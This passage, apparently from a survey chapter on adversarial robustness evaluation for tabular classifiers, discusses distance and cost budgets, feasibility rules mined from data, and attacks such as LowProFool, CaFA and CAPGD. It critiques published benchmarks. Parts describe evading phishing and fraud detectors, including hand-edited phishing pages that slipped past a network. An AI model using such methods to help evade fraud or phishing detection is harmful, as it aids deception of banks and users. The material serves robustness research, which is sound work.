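Some distances weight each column by how much a change in it would matter. An early example for tables is LowProFool, an attack that Ballet, Renard and colleagues introduced in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019). They reason that an expert reviewing a loan application will look hardest at the columns that matter most for the decision, such as income. An attacker who wants to avoid notice should therefore change less important columns, such as the applicant's number of pets. They multiply the change in each column by an importance weight, proportional to the absolute Pearson correlation between that column and the label, and then take the norm.

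Suppose the correlations in the lending example are 0.6 for income and 0.3 for savings. The nearest change under the weighted L2 distance then adds about 4,100 euros to income and 5,500 to savings, compared with 12,000 and 4,000 without weights. The ordinary L2 length of the weighted change is 0.112, slightly more than the 0.1 of the unweighted change.

Their experiments on four credit tables show the same pattern. On average, LowProFool's changes were 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's in the ordinary norm, but they were shorter on every table in the weighted norm, the measure LowProFool was designed for. LowProFool succeeded on about 95% of rows in three tables and 86% in the fourth, while DeepFool succeeded on nearly all rows. An evaluator using only the ordinary norm to compare the attacks would have judged LowProFool the worse one.

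The weights are a rough substitute for expert judgment. Pearson correlation captures only straight-line relationships, so a column that matters in a more complicated way can get a weight close to zero, and the attacker can then change it while using almost none of the distance budget. The experiments also left out all categorical columns without a natural order and treated other discrete columns as continuous. The general idea is still useful, and an attacker who has the training data can compute such weights as easily as the developer can.

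He, Ouyang and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how columns vary together:

**√(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ)**

V is the covariance matrix of the data, which records the variance of each column and how each pair of columns varies together. Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.6. Raising both by half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.56, while raising income and lowering savings by the same amounts gives 1.12, because fewer applicants have high incomes and low savings. The ordinary L2 distance is the same for both.

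This distance doesn't change when a column is rescaled, for example from euros to dollars, which removes much of the ambiguity about scaling. It still depends on the data used to compute V. It is also undefined for a full set of one-hot columns, because they always add up to 1 and V then has no inverse. The evaluator has to drop one column per categorical feature or use a substitute for the inverse, and should report which.

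### Budgets in recent studies

Published budgets look more alike than they are:

| Study | Distance | Size |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (TabAttackBench) | L∞ for three of the attacks, min-max scaling | 0.01 to 1 |
| Li | L∞, min-max scaling | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| Nassiri and colleagues | L∞, standardised columns | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Simonetto and colleagues | L2 | 0.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | L2 plus Hamming | 4.02 to 4.07 |

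For savings in the lending example, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is worth 25,000 euros under min-max scaling but only 2,500 under standardisation.

Simonetto and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.5 in their experiments. An attacker who spread this budget evenly over the 47 columns of LCLD could change each column by only 0.07. An L∞ budget of 0.5 would allow L2 distances of up to 3.4 on the same table.

For adversarial training, the same study used a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. The fraction comes from image research, where each colour value is usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 4/255 is a change of four steps, which people hardly notice. Table columns have no such steps, so the number has no special meaning there. For an income column with a range of 200,000 euros, it corresponds to a change of about 3,100 euros. Even for images, the budget must be stated with a norm. Shirian and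 Vadaei use 4/255 as the average change over all the values in an image and let single values change by about three times as much.

The training budget in that study was therefore much smaller than the attack budget. If 4/255 limits each column separately, the training examples on LCLD lay within an L2 distance of 0.11, while the attacks went up to 0.5. The effect of the training varied widely between models. Under the strongest white-box attack, the robust accuracy of RLN rose from 0.1% to 66.1%, but that of VIME rose only from 6.6% to 14.7%. A test at 0.5 alone can't show whether VIME gained more protection at the smaller distances used in training.

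### Success, closeness and sparsity in TabAttackBench

He et al. ran five attacks on four models and 11 tabular datasets to see whether attacks with high success rates also stay close to the original rows. FGSM, BIM and PGD keep their changes within an L∞ budget (PGD is similar to BIM but starts from a random point). DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner) look for the smallest L2 change that succeeds.

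On Adult and COMPAS, the two tables with the most category columns, the L∞ attacks succeeded more often. They also moved the rows further. These are the results for Adult across the four models, with outliers defined by Mahalanobis distance:

| Attack | Average L2 distance | Changed rows that are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.00 to 0.13 | 14–34% |
| DeepFool | 0.30 to 0.41 | 20–46% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | mostly 0.64 to 1.96 | about 100% |

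He and colleagues conclude that DeepFool strikes the best balance, that C&W makes small changes but often fails, and that the L∞ attacks succeed by making large changes. The broad contrast is believable, since DeepFool and C&W minimise L2 and the comparison measures L2. But part of the difference comes from the set-up. He and colleagues gave the L∞ attacks a budget of 0.3, and FGSM moves columns by the full ε even when a smaller step would do.

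A very small average distance can also mean that the attack did nothing. On phoneme, a table with five numeric columns, C&W had a distance of 0 for logistic regression and changed 0% of the columns, so it returned the original rows. He et al. describe this as exceptional proximity. Ballet et al. avoid the problem by averaging distances only over successful attacks.

Some of the published distances are too large for the stated budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.3 and the 105 columns of Adult, no change can exceed 0.3 × √105 ≈ 3.07 in L2, but PGD averages 4.42 against a simple neural network. On phoneme the L2 limit is 0.67, and PGD averages 1.27 against logistic regression. Some runs probably used a larger budget than the paper states, so the PGD figures are weak evidence of how close PGD stays to the original rows at a budget of 0.3.

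Sparsity, the share of columns that change, also differed. On the purely numeric tables, the L∞ attacks mostly changed 80–100% of the columns and DeepFool changed 17–80%. On Adult and COMPAS, FGSM and BIM changed almost none of the category columns when they attacked neural networks, while PGD changed about half. He and colleagues suggest that PGD's method of staying within the budget helps it handle categories. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. The random step pushes about half of the zeros in the one-hot columns below 0, and clipping restores them to 0. The other half end up slightly above 0. At a budget of 0.3, neither result is a valid swap of one category for another.

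The measured sparsity of an attack also depends on the encoding. An attack that changes all 6 numeric columns of Adult and no categorical columns has changed 43% of the 14 original columns, but under 6% of the 105 encoded ones. The second figure makes the attack look much more selective than it is.

The score used by He and colleagues is the harmonic mean of closeness, sparsity and two other measures, with lower scores for less noticeable changes. They chose this mean so that a bad result on one measure would show, but it has the opposite effect here because small values dominate a harmonic mean. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 have a harmonic mean of about 0.04, well below their limit of 0.181 for an imperceptible attack. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the combined score.

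### How to justify a size

To compare closeness, He and colleagues looked for the ε above which the success rate stopped rising, then used the most common value across models and tables. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks at full strength, but it doesn't show whether a real attacker could make such changes or whether the true label would stay the same. In the lending example, a change of 0.3 is 60,000 euros of income. The method would also give a more robust model a larger budget, because the success rate of attacks on it levels off at a larger ε.

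The reason for choosing a particular budget has to come from the application. Li first converts the budget into original units. With min-max scaling, 0.05 is 5% of each column's range, which is several thousand bytes for a column that counts bytes and 0.05 for a column that can only be 0 or 1. He judges that an attacker could plausibly change most traffic statistics by less than 0.15 by shaping the traffic, and calls 0.30 to 0.50 an exploration of the upper limit. This judgement is informal, but it gives a network engineer a claim to dispute, unlike a budget of 0.15 stated without a reason.

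Ordinary errors in the data suggest a lower end for the range of budgets. If two honest records of the same applicant often differ by 2,000 euros of income, a model whose prediction changes within that margin is unreliable even without an attacker. The upper end is half the smallest distance between rows with different labels, for the reason given earlier. For the diabetes table, with columns scaled to [0, 1], this is 0.055. If the lower end is above the upper end, the columns don't separate the classes well enough for any model to meet the requirement on every row.

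Comparing a change with the distance from a row to its nearest neighbour helps show how large the change is, and an attacker with the training data can make this comparison too. On three of Ballet and colleagues' four credit tables, the successful changes were on average 60% shorter than the distance from a row to its nearest neighbour. On the fourth, Australian Credit, the weighted change was four times the weighted distance to the neighbour. A changed record there could be much further from the original than another customer's record is, so it would be hard to call the change small.

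Where changes cost money, a budget in euros may be easier to justify than any of these distances, as the next section explains.

### Reporting a curve instead of a point

Even a well-justified ε is usually uncertain by a factor of two or more. A change of that size can reverse the ranking of two models, which a test at a single budget would not show. Suppose the minimum adversarial distance is 0.09 for every row under model A, while under model B it is 0.02 for half the rows and 0.5 for the other half. At a budget of 0.05, A is robust on every row and B on half of them. At 0.1, A is robust on none, and B is still robust on half.

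Li's results show how much the measured gap in attack success between types of model can depend on the budget. He computed attacks on a surrogate and tested them on two conventional models and on large language models that classify network traffic from a text description. On CIC-IDS-2018, a network traffic table, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.50 increased the average success rate from 71% to 76% against the language models and from 20% to 50% against the conventional models. The gap therefore shrank from 51 points to 26. Because the budget had so little effect on the language models, they may misclassify traffic when almost any number is altered, which a comparison with random noise could test.

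A curve can also expose a failed search if the measured success rate falls as ε grows, as it did for targeted FGSM on the sensor data. In TabAttackBench, the success rate of BIM against FTTransformer, a neural network for tables, fell from about 35% to nearly 0% on BreastCancer at the largest budget, and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE. The largest budget was 1, which lets the attacker reach any row in the table's range under min-max scaling. The drops disappeared when He and colleagues reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. Someone who had tested only at the largest budget with the default settings might have reported that FTTransformer was almost perfectly robust on BreastCancer.

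An evaluator can correct part of this error without running a new attack. If any attack succeeded on a row at one budget, the evaluator can count that row as vulnerable at every larger budget too. On BreastCancer, the measured rate at a budget of 1 would then be at least 35%. This removes the false drop, but rows that the search missed at every budget are still missed.

The spacing of the budgets also matters, because attack success can rise sharply between neighbouring budgets. On jm1, a table of software measurements, it jumped from almost the starting level to nearly 100% for several attacks and models. TabAttackBench tests no value between 0.1 and 0.3, so a jump in that interval could lie anywhere from 20,000 to 60,000 euros on the income scale of the lending example. Extra budgets near the jump would locate it more precisely. For tables with categories, the curve should also extend past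 the distance needed to change one category to another, which is 1 under L∞ and 1.41 under L2 for ordinary one-hot columns. A curve that stops at 0.5 only tests the model's resistance to changed numbers.

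## Feasibility constraints and cost budgets

A distance budget limits how far a row can move, but many of the rows within that distance could never exist. Close to any real applicant are rows with 3.7 open accounts, or with more open accounts than accounts in total. An evaluator can exclude them with a set of rules, Ω, so that the attacker may use only the perturbations in this set:

**Δ(x) = { δ : d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies every rule in Ω }**

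The rows that satisfy Ω are the valid rows V of the general formula. There are four kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Credit example | A row it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Which columns can change | date of birth stays the same | the same applicant, ten years older |
| Ranges | income is not negative | an income of −5,000 euros |
| Types | the number of open accounts is a whole number | 3.7 open accounts |
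| Relations between columns | open accounts ≤ total accounts | 12 open accounts out of 10 |

If a rule forbids changing a column, whether a modified row is allowed depends on the original row, so the feasible set V can differ between applicants. For example, if age is fixed, an age of 50 is valid for a 50-year-old applicant, but the attacker can't change a 40-year-old applicant's age to 50.

Fixed columns can make up most of a table. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fixes 19 of the 27 input features in LCLD, the credit-scoring table, because the lender controls them. If each of the other eight is a single column, an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them allows a change of 0.18 in each, compared with 0.07 in each if it is spread over all 47 encoded columns.

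In the worked example, freezing one of the two columns changes the L2 distances as follows:

| Goal | Both columns can change | Savings frozen | Income frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer" (untargeted) | 0.1 | 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 |
| "Approve" (targeted) | 0.3 | 1.5/3 = 0.5 | 1.5/4 = 0.375 |

With savings frozen, the attacker has to add about 33,000 euros of income to reach "refer" and 100,000 to reach "approve". At a budget of 0.15, this applicant is vulnerable only without the rule. Rules only remove rows, so adding a rule can't shorten a distance, but it can make a goal unreachable. If the rules also capped income at 170,000 euros, no change to income alone would get this applicant approved.

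### Rules as penalties

An attack that follows gradients can't use a yes-or-no rule directly, because the rule doesn't indicate which direction would help. It needs a number for how badly a row breaks the rule. For open and total accounts, that number can be:

**max(0, open accounts − total accounts)**

If a rule says that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, a row with 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts has a penalty of 2, and every row that satisfies the rule has a penalty of 0. For an equation, such as total debt = mortgage debt + card debt, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. When a row must satisfy two rules, their penalties add up. When satisfying either is enough, the smaller penalty counts. If-then rules fall under the either-or case, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". The penalties also need scaling, or an error of two euros would count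 as much as an error of two accounts.

The attacker then maximises:

**J(x + δ, y) − λ · P(x + δ)**

J is the model's loss on the true label, P is the sum of the penalties and λ sets their weight. If λ is small, a large gain in loss can outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule, so the result may be invalid.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch et al., 2025) tested an attack of this type, C-PGD, on a neural network that detects phishing websites. The network misclassified 99.4% of the changed rows, but only 3.7% of them satisfied the rules. The settings may partly explain the low compliance. The penalty weight was 0.1, and the distance bound was 100, which does not limit changes to a yes/no column.

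A different approach is to search for a misclassified row first and then use a solver to repair it. The solver looks for values that satisfy every rule exactly, but the repaired row may no longer be misclassified.

### Rules mined from data

A new table usually comes without feasibility constraints, so someone has to define them. CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, mines them from the training data.

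CaFA uses denial constraints, which are rules that database engineers use to find corrupt records. A denial constraint lists conditions that can't all hold for a pair of rows. For example, no two loans should have the same amount and term while one has a higher interest rate but a lower instalment than the other. To check a changed row, CaFA pairs it with a genuine training row. If the genuine row is a 36-month loan of 10,000 euros at 8%, with an instalment of 313 euros, then a changed row with the same amount and term but a higher rate can't have an instalment below 313 euros.

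The mining tool keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data breaks it, because otherwise one mistyped record could eliminate a useful rule. Checking every rule against every training row would take too long, so CaFA ranks the rules, favouring short ones with many supporting examples and few violations. In most experiments, CaFA used the top 5,000, each paired with one training row.

To keep the mining fast, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each column only with the same column in the other row. The rule "open accounts ≤ total accounts" compares two different columns, so the tool can only approximate it with fixed numbers, for instance by excluding rows with more than 12 open accounts and at most 12 total accounts.

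CaFA measures the attacker's effort by how far each numeric column moves and how many columns change. No numeric column may move by more than 1/30 of its range, which is about 6,700 euros of income in the lending example, and the attack tries to change as few columns as possible. A categorical column can switch to any other value, and the switch counts only as one changed column. After finding a misclassified row, CaFA passes it to a solver, which may change up to half of the columns to satisfy the rules.

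Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three tables: phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls and the Adult census data. These are the results for a standard neural network, in per cent of all test rows:

| Table | Misclassified before repair | Misclassified and valid before repair | Misclassified after repair | Misclassified and valid after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.0 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 58.5 |
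| Bank | 78.1 | 16.0 | 44.7 | 27.3 |
| Adult | 87.5 | 20.4 | 65.2 | 32.4 |

Before repair, ignoring the rules would have made the attack on the bank table look almost five times as successful as it was. Repair undid many of the misclassifications, but on all three tables it raised the share of rows that were both misclassified and valid. Successful attacks changed an average of three or four of a table's 10 to 13 columns.

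The two earlier attacks that also used the mined rules, C-PGD and a genetic search called MoEvA2, reached at best 43.5% on phishing, 10.9% on bank and 25.4% on Adult. Some of these successes required no attack, because the network already misclassified some rows, including 11% of those in bank. About 88% of genuine bank rows satisfied the rules, so an attacker who changed nothing would have scored nearly 10% if errors and rule violations are unrelated. The earlier attacks' best result on bank is barely higher than that, and part of CaFA's 27.3% probably also comes from rows that were already misclassified.

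The limit on effort was also looser than stated. In successful attacks on the phishing table against TabNet, a second type of network, the largest change to any column averaged 0.05 of that column's range, above the stated limit of 0.033. The solver probably moved some values further after the search had used up the limit.

### Accidental rules

A rule mined from the training data may reflect a coincidence. Suppose no applicant in the lender's training data with savings of 25,000 euros or less earns more than 110,000 euros. A mining tool could turn this pattern into a rule. The applicant in the worked example has savings of exactly 25,000 euros and, with savings frozen, needs an income just above 113,000 euros to reach "refer". The mined rule excludes that income, so no attack succeeds at any budget, and the evaluator would report that the model is robust for this applicant. But people with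 that income and those savings exist, and the lender's form would accept their applications.

An accidental rule therefore makes a model look more robust than it is, while a missing rule makes it look less robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both kinds of error. Completeness is the share of genuine test rows that satisfy all the rules. Soundness is the share of deliberately broken rows that the rules exclude. On the bank table they found:

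| Rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mined rules | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 mined rules | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million (7,000 rules, 500 training rows each) | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules from an older method (Valiant's) | 99.1% | 7.9% |

The largest rule set caught every broken row but also excluded 86% of the genuine ones. Even the chosen set of 5,000 rules excluded about one genuine row in eight.

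The choice of rules also changed the attack's success rate. Against the same network, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of the bank rows with a small, permissive set of rules, but on about 30% with a set close to the chosen one. Some of the drop comes from the larger set correctly excluding more impossible rows, but some must come from it excluding possible ones.

The soundness figures depend on which rows count as broken, and that classification is also doubtful. Ben-Tov and colleagues created the broken bank rows by violating four rules derived in an earlier paper. One rule requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, and another requires administrative staff to have secondary education. Nearly every row satisfies the rules, but a married 40-year-old student is a possible customer, so a rule set that excludes her is wrongly scored as correct.

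Checking mined rules on new data can miss rare exceptions, which an attacker may look for. If none of 10,000 new rows breaks a rule, the share of exceptions in the population could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 300 people in a million. It is safer to check, for each rule that blocks an attack, whether the lender's system would reject the record. An evaluator who can't check all of these rules could report results with and without the mined rules.

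Sheatsley and colleagues used the older method in the table on the phishing dataset and concluded that constraints make models more robust, because their attacks succeeded on at most 60% of rows. CaFA succeeded on 87.6% under constraints from the same method, so the robustness they reported was at least partly due to weak attacks.

### A limit on likelihood

Zhou and colleagues (ICML 2026) object that rule mining finds only a few high-confidence rules and misses most of the dependencies in a table. Their attack replaces the rules with a limit on how unlikely the changed row may be.

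They first train small neural networks to predict each column from the columns that seem to influence it, for example the tax bracket from income. A row's score, L, measures how badly the predictions fit it. For a numeric column, the contribution to the score is:

**(actual value − predicted value)² / (2σ²)**

Here σ² is the variance of the prediction errors in the training data. Suppose σ is 0.1 for savings, predicted savings rise by 0.5 for each unit of income, and the applicant's savings equal the prediction. If the attacker raises income by 0.167 without changing savings, savings are then 0.083 below the new prediction, which adds 0.35 to the score.

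The attack has to satisfy two limits at once:

**d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ γ**

Let ψ = L(x + δ) − L(x) − γ be the amount by which the change exceeds the likelihood limit. The attack subtracts a penalty proportional to max(0, ψ)², which is zero when the row is within the limit. It also subtracts λψ, where λ starts at zero and grows while the row is outside the limit. When the attacker changes one column, the attack moves the dependent columns by the predicted amount. Zhou and colleagues call this a ripple.

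With an L2 budget of 0.5, the new attack lowered TabTransformer's accuracy on LCLD from 69.5% to 5.1%, while the best of six other attacks lowered it to 27.9%. The new attack produced the lowest robust accuracy in 45 of 50 settings, although four of those were ties in which no attack changed any labels. The comparison also favours the new attack because Zhou and colleagues counted a changed row as valid only if it met their own likelihood limit, which the other attacks were not designed to satisfy.

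Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that the changes are realistic by testing their attack on small artificial tables whose relations they had chosen. On a table with four columns in a chain, the average deviation from the true relations was 0.14 for their attack and 1.59 for CAPGD, a gradient attack. CAPGD fooled the model slightly more often, reducing its accuracy to 8.3%, compared with 13.9% for their attack. On the LCLD dataset, an anomaly detector trained on ordinary rows flagged 10% of the successful rows from their attack, 21% of those from CaFA and 50% of those from CAPGD.

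The limit is hard to interpret. A setting of γ = 0.5 means the median score of the training rows, not a score of 0.5, so a typical row may double its score. A likelihood limit also has the same weakness as an accidental rule, because it can exclude rare applicants who exist. It may also admit impossible applicants. If total debt differs from the sum of its parts by 50 euros, the score may hardly change, but a simple check would reject the record.

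### The row and the object behind it

All the attacks so far operate in feature space, meaning they edit the numbers in a row. A real attacker usually has to change the object the row describes, such as a website, a payment or a payslip, and a program or a clerk then produces the row from it. Even if a row is valid, the attacker may not be able to make the object it describes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 11 real phishing pages that their network had detected. They computed the features of each page, ran the attack on the resulting row and then tried to edit the page by hand to match the changed row. For one page, matching the row meant making the address one character longer with one digit fewer, and adding a mail function to the code. The edited page looked and worked as before, and the network no longer detected it.

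This succeeded for at most 6 of the 11 pages (about 55%). With so few pages, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. Changing as few columns as possible worked just as well without the mined rules, because the rules missed subtle relations, such as that two shares of a page's links can't add up to more than 100%. Meeting the mined rules is therefore weak evidence that a row is realisable, and a small number of changed columns may be a better sign.

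One action can also change several columns. If an applicant opens a new account, the numbers of open and total accounts both rise by one, and the average age of the accounts falls. An attack that edits one column at a time may never try this combination, although it is easy to carry out.

The ripple in Zhou and colleagues' attack imitates only the side effects of real changes. People who earn more tend to save more, so the attack raises savings along with income. A forged payslip, however, raises the recorded income without changing the recorded savings. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the attacker changes the applicant's circumstances or only the record of them, which also determines whether the true label stays the same.

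### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues propose to limit the attacker's changes by money instead of by distance from the original input. They argue that the limit should depend on whether the attacker could afford the change and would profit from it.

They define two kinds of attacker. The cost-bounded attacker looks for a feasible row x′ that the model misclassifies, subject to:

**c(x, x′) ≤ ε**

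Here c is the cost of turning x into x′, for example in dollars, and ε is the attacker's budget. Unlike a distance, c need not be symmetric, so raising a value can cost more than lowering it.

The utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x′) from a successful attack, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment, and goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ:

**g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ**

If the change doesn't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each row its own budget, g(x) − τ. The attacker can allow for the risk of getting caught by subtracting the expected loss from the gain.

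In one example, Kireev and colleagues calculate the cost of raising a credit score by piggybacking, in which a person with a good credit record shares a credit account with somebody else for a fee. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1, that the person sharing the account has a score of 1, and that each round moves the buyer's score to the average of the two. Raising a score from s to s′ then takes log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′)) rounds, which they price at $10,000 each. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large.

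Suppose an applicant with a score of 0.5 wants a loan of $50,000 and insists on a profit of at least $20,000. The budget is $30,000, enough for three rounds, which raise the score to about 0.94. For a loan of $15,000, the budget would be negative, so the applicant would not try. A single distance budget for every row can't represent this difference.

On IEEECIS, a table of card payments, the attacker could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for $20. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125 across the three types of model tested. TabNet fared worst, and attacks succeeded on nearly every test payment. On HomeCredit, a table of home-loan applications, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as profit, which is right only if the borrower never repays.

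Kireev and colleagues also trained models to resist these attackers. Training against a given cost budget protected models against attackers who spent up to roughly that amount. On HomeCredit, however, it did little against profit-seeking attackers, and some settings raised their profit. These attackers spend more on larger loans, but the training used the same budget for every row. Training against profit-seeking attackers protected better against them, and on HomeCredit it also helped against attackers with a fixed budget.

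They compared every defence with a model that ignores all the columns the attacker can change. Such a model is perfectly robust at any budget, and the only question is how much accuracy it loses:

| Table | Ordinary model | Model without the changeable columns |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot (detecting automated accounts) | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEECIS | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% |

On TwitterBot, ignoring the columns an attacker can change barely reduces accuracy, so no more sophisticated defence is needed. A model that ignores the changeable columns is a useful baseline for any threat model that fixes some of the columns, because a less accurate defence has no advantage over it.

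### Distance or cost

Critics of distance budgets object that a norm ball, the set of all rows within ε of x, contains impossible records and excludes large changes that an attacker could easily make. The first objection is easier to answer, because rules can remove the impossible records.

Defenders of the norm ball reply that it makes studies comparable and gives a conservative bound. The bound is conservative only if the ball contains every change the attacker can make. In that case, a proof that no row in the ball is misclassified covers all of those changes, whatever they cost, and the impossible records only make the test harder than necessary.

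The card payments show how that condition can fail. Switching the device type costs 10 cents, but with ordinary one-hot columns it moves the row by an L2 distance of 1.41. All three columns that the attacker could change are categorical, so an L2 budget of 0.5 wouldn't allow any valid change, and every model would appear perfectly robust. With $10 to spend, the attack succeeded in about 45% of cases, averaged over the three types of model. A new card costs $20, so these successful attacks could change only the device type and the email domain, and each cost at most 30 cents.

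A larger ball includes the cheap change but can also allow any change to the numeric columns. In the lending example, income and savings both run from 0 to 1, so no two applicants are more than 1.41 apart. If the lender's table also had a device column, a budget large enough for one switch of device would let the attacker choose any income and savings instead, and only a model that ignored both could pass the test. The evaluator could freeze the expensive columns, but the 10-cent change of device and the $20 change of card would still count as equally large.

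Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that someone has to set the costs by hand for each application, so a cost-based method doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences rely on the defender correctly estimating the attacker's costs, budget and gains. Many of their own cost figures are rough guesses, such as $1,000 for any change that requires a forged document. They also treated the columns an attacker can change as independent, so their experiments leave out the relations between columns discussed above.

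The defender doesn't need exact prices. If a model withstands every change that costs up to $100 at the assumed prices, it also withstands any attacker who has $100 and pays more for each change. The guarantee therefore still holds when the assumed prices are too low, just as it does when a perturbation ball is too large. It can fail when the defender sets a price too high or overlooks a cheap way to make a change.

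Cost budgets and norm balls are also closely related. When the cost of each numeric change is proportional to its size, a cost budget defines a weighted L1 ball, with each column's cost per unit as its weight. An unweighted norm also weights the columns implicitly, through their scaling and encoding. Norm balls therefore make studies comparable only if the studies scale and encode the columns in the same way.

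Some attack costs cannot be expressed as a distance norm. The phishing study found that editing a few characters of a web address takes little effort, while a drastic change may require buying a new domain. A bank that wants to know whether fraud would be profitable should therefore estimate the price of each change, and estimate low where it is unsure. For comparing models on public datasets, where nobody knows the attacker's costs, a distance budget with feasibility rules is more practical, as long as it allows the category changes an attacker could easily make.

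## Measuring robustness under a stated threat model

A successful attack proves that a row is vulnerable, but an attack that doesn't search every permitted change can miss vulnerable rows. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

A proof that no permitted change alters a row's predicted label, often called a certificate, helps set a lower limit on robust accuracy, while attacks set an upper limit. Suppose a model classifies 100 rows correctly, an attack succeeds on 60 of them, and a separate method certifies 25 of the others. True robust accuracy on these rows is between 25% and 40%, with 15 rows undecided. A better attack or certification method can narrow this range by deciding some of those 15 rows. An exact method decides all of them, so the two limits meet.

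### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Exact answers are possible for boosted trees and random forests because every tree has a finite number of leaves and gives one constant value in each. Suppose the lender's model adds up two small trees that use only income, and approves an applicant if the total is positive:

| Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.42 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
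| 0.42 to 0.45 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| above 0.45 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The applicant in the worked example has an income of 0.4, so a budget of 0.1 allows incomes from 0.3 to 0.5. This range touches all three intervals. The largest total is −0.5, which proves that no change within the budget gets the applicant approved.

A faster method adds up the largest value that each tree can give within the budget, here 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The real total can never exceed this sum, so a negative sum would prove that the applicant is safe. A positive sum is inconclusive because the trees may reach their largest values at different incomes. That happens here, so the method fails to certify an applicant who is safe.

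Checking every combination of leaves soon becomes impossible. An ensemble of 200 trees with 64 leaves each has up to 64²⁰⁰ combinations, although most contain leaves whose conditions contradict each other. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) writes the search for the nearest misclassified row as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can prove that no misclassified row is closer than the one it found, but its running time can grow steeply with the size of the ensemble. Linear feasibility rules, such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts", can be added to the program as constraints.

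The tabular benchmarks described below use attacks and no certificates, so all of their robust accuracies are upper limits.

### How gradient attacks fail

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats two operations. It takes a step in the direction that raises the model's loss J, and if the step leaves the set of points within the budget, it returns to the nearest point inside:

**x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · ∇J(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))**

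Here η is the step size and P is the projection back into the budget. With an L∞ budget, the attack usually keeps only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does.

The gradient of a tree ensemble is zero almost everywhere. In the example above, raising the applicant's income from 0.40 to 0.41 changes neither tree's output, so the attacker doesn't learn which direction to move. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by making small changes and querying the model, has the same problem, so testing with it can make a model look much more robust than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained XGBoost on a phishing table, where it was 98.1% accurate, and averaged its accuracy under attack over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per column. The average was 98.0% under ZOO and 36.2% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise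 the loss.

More computation would not have helped ZOO. It already used 980 queries per row at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and in a separate test ten times as many steps did not lower XGBoost's average accuracy. The gap between the two attacks was smaller for the random forest on the same table, which had 91.5% accuracy under ZOO and 79.3% under Square Attack. Flat prediction surfaces probably also explain why ZOO changed no labels when Silva and colleagues tried it on CatBoost.

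Neural networks do have useful gradients, but poorly chosen attack settings can still make them look more robust than they are. On UNSW-NB15, a network-intrusion table, the average accuracy of a small neural network was 71.3% under single-step FGSM. Under ten steps of PGD, it was 76.1% with a step size of 0.01 and 67.4% with a step size of 0.10. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a column by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, so at budgets above 0.1 the attack searched a smaller region than the stated one. This explains the weakness of the small steps better than the projection, which Rajhans and Khawarev blame.

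None of these attacks enforced feasibility rules. When an attack must follow such rules, a gradient step that raises the loss may break one, and the attack can get stuck among invalid rows.

### CAPGD and the combined attack

CPGD, an early constrained version of PGD, subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss. In their 2024 paper, Simonetto and colleagues replaced it with CAPGD, which works as follows:

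1. Start from the original row, and in a second run from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a step that raises the loss minus the penalties, and blend it with the previous step.
3. Project the result back into the budget.
4. Repair the equations. If a rule defines one column in terms of others, such as total debt, overwrite that column with the value the rule requires.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

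The first step size is twice the budget, so the attack can cross the whole permitted region in one step and then refine its search. Both the adaptive steps and the repair can strengthen the attack. TabNet's robust accuracy on the intensive-care table WIDS was 42.3% without adaptive steps, compared with 10.2% under the full attack. Without repair after each step, its robust accuracy on LCLD was 30.4% instead of 6.3%, but leaving out the repair made almost no difference on URL and WIDS.

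The second component, MOEVA, is a genetic search that needs only the model's output probabilities. It keeps a population of candidate rows, combines and mutates them, and selects for rows that get a low probability for the true class, stay close to the original and break few rules. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. This order made CAA up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

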